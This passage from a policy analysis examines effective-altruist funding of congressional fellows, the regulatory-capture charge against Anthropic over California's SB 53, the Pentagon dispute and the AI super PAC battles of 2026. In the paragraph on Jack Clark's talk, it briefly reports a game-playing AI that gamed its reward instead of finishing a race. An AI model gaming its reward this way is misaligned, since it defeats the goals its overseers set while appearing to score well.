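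It is also not unusual for fellows to work on important bills and investigations. A Horizon fellow who drafts an AI bill is doing much the same job as fellows from TechCongress, which places technologists on Capitol Hill and advertises their work there. Its fellows helped to draft a House antitrust report on technology monopolies and managed an investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations, according to TechCongress' *Our impact*. They also helped to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

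The programs differ in how closely the funder's cause matches the fellows' work. A political science association has no stake in most of what its fellows work on. Horizon's first funder was already trying to persuade Washington to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and it paid for AI specialists at a time when Congress had very few. Venkatasubramanian saw a precedent in Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. The practice therefore wasn't new, but Schmidt's funding had also drawn criticism.

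### The charge after 2023

By the time of the Examiner's article, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fifteen placements are too few to show that Horizon prefers Republicans, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a Democratic staffing operation. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, had also taken fellows.

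The Examiner's complaint was about export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support because they want to keep China from getting the most powerful AI. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both got offers to continue working in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

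In April 2026 the Bull Moose Project went further, saying that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving had "embedded EA-aligned personnel" across Senate offices, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the State Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It called for scrutiny of the fellowships. Bordelon had named all of these places except the institute in 2023. Bull Moose mainly added a claim about the fellows' beliefs and made them part of a story about Democratic money. The claim about beliefs is doubtful as a description of the whole group. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' views varied widely, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. Bull Moose's summary doesn't mention the Republican offices that chose to take fellows.

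The charge has had little visible effect on the programme. By the autumn of 2026, no congressional inquiry into Horizon, new rule on outside-funded staff or cancelled placement seems to have become public, although an office can turn a fellow down without telling anyone. Lawmakers were willing to pursue nonprofits over AI. *Congressional investigations*, a tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, lists a letter asking the tax authorities to examine groups with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party over campaigns against American data centres. That letter concerned suspected foreign influence, a suspicion that a domestic foundation doesn't raise in the same way.

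Horizon was meanwhile expanding. In its July 2026 recruitment notice, it claimed that nearly every fellow found a host, and it advertised a second program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to place experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Recruitment notices tend to sound confident, and this one came out before the administration's attacks on effective altruism that September. Still, Horizon is unlikely to have planned new placements in Trump's executive branch if agencies had stopped taking its people.

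A similar accusation did more damage to the Truman Scholarship, a federally funded programme for students. After the conservative site The College Fix reported on it at length, a House committee moved to reform it (Rodriguez 2026, *Truman Scholarship, a Democrat 'Talent Pipeline,' on Path to Reform*). Congress can rewrite the terms of a scholarship it funds, but Horizon takes no government money, so its opponents would have to change the rules for every outside-funded fellow, including those Republican offices want to keep.

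Conservatives could also copy the model. The Bull Moose Project took on four fellows in the first half of 2026 and later advertised for a part-time research fellow on AI and intelligence. Buzzetti's *Research Fellow, Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists the fellow's duties as publishing papers, appearing in conservative media and supporting briefings on Capitol Hill. That fellow works for Bull Moose and speaks for it in public, so lawmakers at a briefing know whose views they are hearing. The role is much smaller than a year-long placement in a senator's office.

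### Did the fellows change policy?

Fellows took part in policy work, but the record doesn't show whether any law or rule would have turned out differently without them. An office that wants an AI fellow usually already intends to act on AI, so host offices would produce more AI bills than others even if the fellows had no effect. The same problem applies to Banks's bill, since many Republicans who are hawkish on China want tighter chip controls and have never thought about effective altruism. His fellow may have supplied the idea, improved the drafting or worked on something else.

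Horizon could help answer this. Most fellows get several offers, so some offices must have wanted a fellow who chose another host. Comparing what those offices later did with what the host offices did would remove much of the bias, though the result would be rough because there are so few placements.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote that he had shared a detailed AI licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research the same month. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September, and Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that he and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's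 analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House order on AI. Matheny had an interest in claiming influence, and RAND says that funders don't affect its conclusions. But he named specific policies, and nobody has made a comparable claim about a Horizon fellow.

The fellowship is probably a very weak signal to voters. To hold a fellow against a bill, a voter would have to learn that the senator has one, that Horizon pays the salary, that Moskovitz helped fund Horizon, and that he gives to Democrats. Most people will never hear the first of these facts. When the wider accusation reached Fox News in September 2026, the headline, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), led with his connection to Facebook, which readers could at least recognize.

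The signal is probably stronger inside Congress. A Republican chief of staff choosing between two equally good candidates may now see the one from Horizon as a small political risk. Colleagues may discount a fellow's memo on AI danger because of who funds the fellow, even when the memo is right. Neither reaction would be public, so the lack of any inquiry or lost placement doesn't rule them out.

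## Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

Unlike most foundations and fellows, Anthropic has a product to sell. Critics can therefore attack it without mentioning a political party, by arguing that it wants AI rules because they would make it money. David Sacks made this charge in October 2025. Over the next year, the charge merged with the complaint that Anthropic was a company of Democrats.

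### The exchange of October 2025

The quarrel began with a talk that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But he argued that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". As evidence, he cited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, launched the month before, which sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He also recalled a boat-racing game from his time at OpenAI in 2016, in which the AI player never finished the race because it had learned to score more by circling back to the same barrel and setting itself on fire each time. And he worried that AI systems were starting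 to write parts of the software used to build their successors.

Clark's proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that since some crisis would surely come, people should have policy ideas and a transparency regime ready. A reader who already distrusted Anthropic could read this as a plan and conclude that the company was waiting for a scare.

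Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Clark answered that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard.

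A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He said Anthropic preferred one federal standard but had backed California's law because Congress was too slow. He also listed the policies on which he and the Trump administration agreed, and quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval.

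Vance was a sensible choice for Republican readers. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic at about the same time. He was probably less helpful with those readers, since he is one of the Democrats' largest donors.

### What capture predicts

Nobody can observe Anthropic's motives directly, but if the company is pursuing regulatory capture, the rules it supports should burden its rivals more than itself, with thresholds that exempt it where possible. Its lobbying should also favor rules that help its business and oppose rules that hurt it.

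Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, so the rule would take about 0.3% of it. A rival with revenue of $100 million would lose 20%. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, so Anthropic can't rebut the charge just by pointing out that it would have to comply. But if the rule exempts small firms, most of this advantage disappears.

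California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the natural test of the charge. It was the most prominent of the state laws Sacks criticized, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, a few weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents.

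Anthropic was not principally responsible for this law. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The transparency rules drew on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explained in July 2025.

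A suspicious reader could still point out that one of those experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, co-led the governor's group and also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law. Two of his co-authors have since gone to Coefficient Giving, and Dean Ball, who advised the study and had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, has gone to OpenAI. These moves are relevant to concerns about revolving doors and show how small the field is, but they don't show that Cuéllar favoured Anthropic in 2025, when he didn't work there.

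### Which start-ups SB 53 reaches

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a company becomes a "frontier developer" under the law when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if its revenue for the previous year was also above $500 million.

Amodei wrote that the law exempts any company below $500 million in revenue and therefore applies only to the very largest, which isn't quite right. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on its frontier models, with details such as release dates, intended uses and restrictions.

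| Company | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Sells a product that runs on another company's model | None |
| Trains its own models, all with 10^26 operations or fewer | None |
| Trains a model above 10^26, with revenue of $500 million or less | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Trains a model above 10^26, with revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework and risk assessments |

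Few start-ups can afford to train a model large enough to fall in the third row. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that can spend that much on one model can also afford to publish the model's release date and intended uses.

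Ownership can move a small lab into the last row. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that the revenue of a developer's affiliates counts too, potentially including that of major investors. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate by control, so an ordinary minority investor's revenue shouldn't count, but a parent company's would.

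The history of the revenue threshold also counts against the claim that Anthropic was plotting against start-ups. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested a cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and invited start-ups to comment. SB 53's threshold was also $100 million until legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic's revenue was far above both figures, so the higher threshold did not directly benefit it but did exempt some smaller competitors. Amodei says the company supported the exemption and had proposed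 an early version of it.

Anthropic's large rivals didn't act as if the law would hurt them either. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company was "pleased" with it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Support also wasn't limited to the left. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

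### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 complicates this account. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal on how to pace AI development, not discussing SB 53, but his figure can be compared with the law's. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, another Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. SB 53 also counts that stage.

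The disclosure doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law. It covers only "most" models, and a commenter on the same post thought the company's strongest, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework. But transparency reports are required only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without California requiring a report on them, although it publishes long safety documents anyway.

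Sacks has a better argument now than he had in 2025, because Anthropic endorsed a law whose computing threshold leaves out most of its recent products, while a rival that trained less efficiently could have to file reports on models that were no more capable. The theory of regulatory capture predicts thresholds much like this one.

Other evidence makes the absence of many Claude models from California's regulation look more like luck than design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI inspired the high computing thresholds in American bills, so Anthropic didn't need to invent California's. Kaplan's statement covers models released in 2026, and it is unclear what Anthropic expected when it endorsed the bill. In June 2026, months before the disclosure, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules that would start at 10^25 operations,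 a tenth of California's figure. Those rules would probably bring many of the missing models back under regulation, which is hard to explain if Anthropic's aim was to keep them out.

Anthropic's supporters can also cite the disclosure. If a company can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a start-up can compete at the frontier without being subject to SB 53. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had predicted the opposite problem, that more and more developers would cross the threshold as computing became cheaper. The law requires a state department to review the definitions every year, so California could correct for either problem.

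The disclosure is bad news for people who want the law to catch dangerous models. Total computing was already an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that training a model to reason adds far more capability per operation than the initial training on text. Kaplan's own data also suggest this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

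### Does the lobbying follow the profits?

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. The company spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. Gizmodo notes that it opposed a similar California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53, and Anthropic became more favorable to it only after its author softened it. A company seeking regulatory capture would prefer the lighter law, but so would one that sincerely thought the stricter bill was badly designed.

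Anthropic's position on China is just as hard to interpret. Amodei says Anthropic is the only frontier company that refuses to sell AI services to Chinese-controlled firms, and that this costs it significant revenue. He also wants to keep advanced American chips out of China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic may gain more from a good reputation than from any burden that regulation places on start-ups. It supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Amodei's account of that support as a way to show investors the advantages of complying early. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company has previously distinguished itself from rivals by calling for its own regulation. This benefits Anthropic commercially, but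 gaining customers through trust isn't regulatory capture. The sums at stake have also grown. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

The capture argument is stronger against what Anthropic has asked for since SB 53. Its June 2026 framework would require independent tests and let governments block dangerous releases. Anthropic already tests its models heavily, so the added cost would be lower for it than for a company with no testing in place. The proposal would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. That threshold protects ordinary start-ups but could cover a well-funded newcomer before it has much to sell. In August, Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that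 license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

California may go further than Anthropic. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout development. If legislators wrote these into law without a revenue threshold, small developers would bear the kind of burden that Sacks wrongly attributed to SB 53.

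### From a commercial charge to a partisan one

By October 2025 Sacks had also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei answered by citing a study from the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than most major competitors. He conceded that no company's model is perfectly balanced.

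Anthropic's hiring gave its critics another partisan argument. The company hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. Amodei replied that every major AI company hires from both parties, that Anthropic had recruited Republicans too, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. This didn't persuade the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) paraphrases Trump's aides and allies as thinking the company had too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". Part of that complaint was cultural, so hiring a few more Republicans would not have fully answered it.

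Policy disagreements added to the strain. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. That December, Amodei tried to repair relations through meetings in Washington that his company called productive, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. In June 2026, while Trump was urging Congress to do away with the state rules, Anthropic again asked Congress not to override the states without a "rigorous" federal law (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*).

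### The Pentagon dispute

The open break came in February 2026 over military use of Claude. Anthropic had held a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon since July 2025, and Claude was running on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

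The administration argued that the government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden missions might refuse at a bad moment. Anthropic answered that its models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, that AI made surveillance possible on a scale the law hadn't anticipated, and that its limits on these two uses had not obstructed any mission it knew of. Both positions have some merit. Military suppliers don't usually set conditions on how their products are used in war, but a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily buy from someone else.

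Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Even the Bull Moose Project, which sides with the administration, says that label was previously reserved for adversary nations. Anthropic sued in March 2026. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and found them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Neither ruling was final, and Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June.

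This dispute is hard to reconcile with a strategy of regulatory capture. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, which was worth about $100 million a year, but a government-wide ban and pressure on defence contractors threatened much more. A company that cared only about winning favourable federal rules would probably have given in.

The dispute made the partisan frame much simpler. After February, a Republican voter needed to know only what the president had called Anthropic, not anything about donors. The Bull Moose Project then presented the whole conflict as the result of "ideological homogeneity" inside the company, although some conservatives also distrust the government on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

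### Is Anthropic an effective altruist company?

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology", as Curi and Caputo recount. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document that sets out Claude's values, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement.

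The people making these denials probably don't identify with the movement, but they have a strong interest in saying so, and they don't dispute the company's ties to it. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's FTX were both early investors. Someone can reject the label and still share the movement's funders, friends and fear of AI catastrophe, so the denials give critics who care about influence little reason to drop their concerns. But those critics need more evidence to claim that the movement directs the company.

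In September 2026, a memo circulating in the White House named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the effective altruist network. Some months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump. A senior official told the reporters Curi and Caputo that the White House had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Amodei and Trump had met at an energy summit in Pennsylvania in 2025 and, by Amodei's account, had a good conversation.

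## The rival super PACs of 2025 and the 2026 elections

Anthropic became a large political donor in February 2026, the same month it broke with the Pentagon. By then, two networks of super PACs were raising money to influence AI regulation. Investors and executives who wanted light regulation had started Leading the Future, and two former members of Congress who wanted more safeguards had started Public First in response. Each network supported candidates from both parties, which should have made it harder to present either cause as partisan.

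### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and announced about $100 million. It wants one national rulebook for AI that would override state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Its other backers include the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

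Build American AI, the linked 501(c)(4), runs ads about policy rather than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring of 2026 and seemed ready to target politicians who wanted state AI rules. Its donors aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much they overlap with the super PAC's donors.

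Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First later in 2025. Its parent is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a bipartisan one called Public First. Stewart said that protecting children, defending workers and keeping technology from China "are not partisan issues", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

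The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some guardrails and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over federal preemption of state laws, and even there, Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

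Several other groups joined in. Meta funded super PACs on AI policy in Texas and California, and it and Google backed a third focused on California's legislature, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, started You Can Push Back, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. David Sacks backed Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

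Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by technology workers, in 2026. It had only about $400,000 at the end of June. It wants strong safety rules and workers' rights, and it accuses AI billionaires of trying to buy elections. A critic could call it partisan by pointing to its founders. Public First was led by a Republican and a Democrat, so a critic had to look into its funding to make the same charge.

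### Promises, receipts and spending

The total a group says it has raised can be much larger than the receipts in its filings, and both can differ from what it spends. The independent researcher Molly White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding contributions, committee funds and election spending together, because they are the same money at different stages.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
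|---|---|---|
| Highest fundraising total announced by mid-2026 | $140 million | $80 million |
| Super PAC receipts | About $75 million | $12.9 million, and probably about $10 million more from its nonprofit |
| Spending on congressional races | At least $34 million | At least $23.3 million |

Leading the Future's super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025 and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios reported that the $25 million came entirely from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave almost all of the total of about $75 million. The filings suggest a super PAC funded mainly by one venture firm and one married couple, although journalists often call it the AI industry's super PAC.

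Some of the other $65 million the network announced may have gone to affiliated groups, and some may never have arrived. In the autumn, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter.

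Public First's funding is harder to trace because the nonprofit holds much of it. Anthropic gave $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given, but the group hasn't published a list of donors, and the sources of about $60 million aren't public.

Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in White's database, lists $12.9 million in receipts and $23.3 million in spending for the three super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter. The database probably omits that transfer, which is close to the $10.4 million difference between spending and receipts. The election filings don't show who originally gave that money.

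Leading the Future names its super PAC donors but discloses little about where their money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Think Big paid one of them, Lantern Production Consultants, $21.3 million for a wide range of services. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that this arrangement hid the consultants and advertisers who did the work. Leading the Future has called its tactics legal, and the commission has too few members to act on the complaint.

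### Anthropic's gifts and their terms

When Anthropic (2026) announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against AI safeguards. It also said its policies weren't partisan and would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. A week later, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support a House candidate. A reader would naturally have assumed that Anthropic was paying for his advertisements.

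Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. The question was fair because Anthropic had held a Pentagon agreement since July 2025. Major newspapers and Transformer itself had also misreported how the money could be used, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them.

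In July Anthropic gave the group another $20 million, and this time it announced the terms at once. Both gifts were for public education and policy work, and the group couldn't use either to support or oppose candidates at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026).

The restriction only partly separates Anthropic from elections. Under the usual reading of the rules, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on elections. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education therefore allows it to spend almost a dollar from another donor on elections. Public education can also closely resemble campaigning. In one advertisement, the group told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him in support of AI safeguards.

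According to Transformer, the confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians and donors took it for a credible counterweight to Leading the Future. The confusion also made it easy for opponents to call all its candidates Anthropic's. That label was especially damaging after February, when the president was attacking the company by name.

Dario Amodei's own gift of $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May had no such limits, and the committee could spend it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million in June, most of it from Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, an engineer who gave just under $1 million. The public learned of these gifts in mid-July, three weeks after the primary on which the network had spent most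 of its money.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so winning the Democratic primary effectively means winning the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former data scientist at Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In November, Leading the Future named him as its first target, and its backers pledged $10 million to defeat him.

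Before signing the law, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties, and Leading the Future supported the final version. It still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Legislators in other states could see what might happen to them if they sponsored an AI bill, even if the industry could accept its final text.

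Think Big's early advertising was about AI. One advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Another, about Palantir, accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Think Big had spent $326,000 on that advertisement by the time Bores's campaign sent a letter calling its statements false and defamatory, according to a news report copied on the Longterm Wiki. Bores says he left Palantir because it signed a deal to help the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Lonsdale backed Leading the Future.

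In the Democratic primary, each side tied the other to Republicans or rich donors. Neither called AI safety a Democratic project, which would have been a poor attack in that setting. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that three of the five commercials in one break of a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores. In its commercial, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In one of the two commercials supporting him, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC that "Trump's megadonors" had funded to destroy him.

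His rivals used donors in much the same way on stage. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, condemned the spending against Bores but said voters were hearing "half the story", because Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect him and a crypto billionaire had spent $3.5 million. The crypto figure was about right, since Larsen's committee reported $3.3 million, but Lasher was wrong to say Anthropic was paying the other million. Its corporate gift couldn't be used in the race, although the network it supported was already spending more than a million dollars there. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, said Bores's proposed regulation would be "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control. Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic eight months earlier, while working in the Trump White House.

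Bores answered that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party". He told Newsday that the race was a contest between ideologies, not companies. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that he welcomed the spending by Leading the Future, which opposed him, and called it "a credential".

Donations from individual employees fit his description of the race better than they fit most headlines, which described a contest between two companies. By around the start of June, Anthropic employees had given him $186,000 in 56 contributions, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. OpenAI employees had given him $57,500 in 21 contributions, while their company's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him.

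Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent heavily to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised much the same AI agenda as Bores.

It is hard to tell how the money affected the race. The attacks seem to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, and he finished ahead of a Kennedy. But Lasher was already the favourite. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Safety groups also outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin, with most of their spending near the end. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $3 million by the start of June and $13.2 million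 in all. In the last weeks of the campaign, voters probably saw more AI money spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

### Why the totals for the race differ

Published totals for AI spending on Bores range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million. The lowest comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept.

| Source | Total | Groups included |
|---|---|---|
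| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two networks |
| Stan | About $23 million | The two networks |
| WYSU | More than $23 million | Groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | AI super PACs in general |
| WYSU | More than $29 million | AI and technology groups in general |

All the sources that split the money put Leading the Future's share at about $8 million, so they disagree about the money spent for Bores. The $21.3 million total combines $8.1 million against him with Jobs and Democracy PAC's $13.2 million for him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, or about $1.8 million more. Committees report late campaign spending in quick notices and again in regular filings, so one count may include a duplicate or the other may miss a payment.

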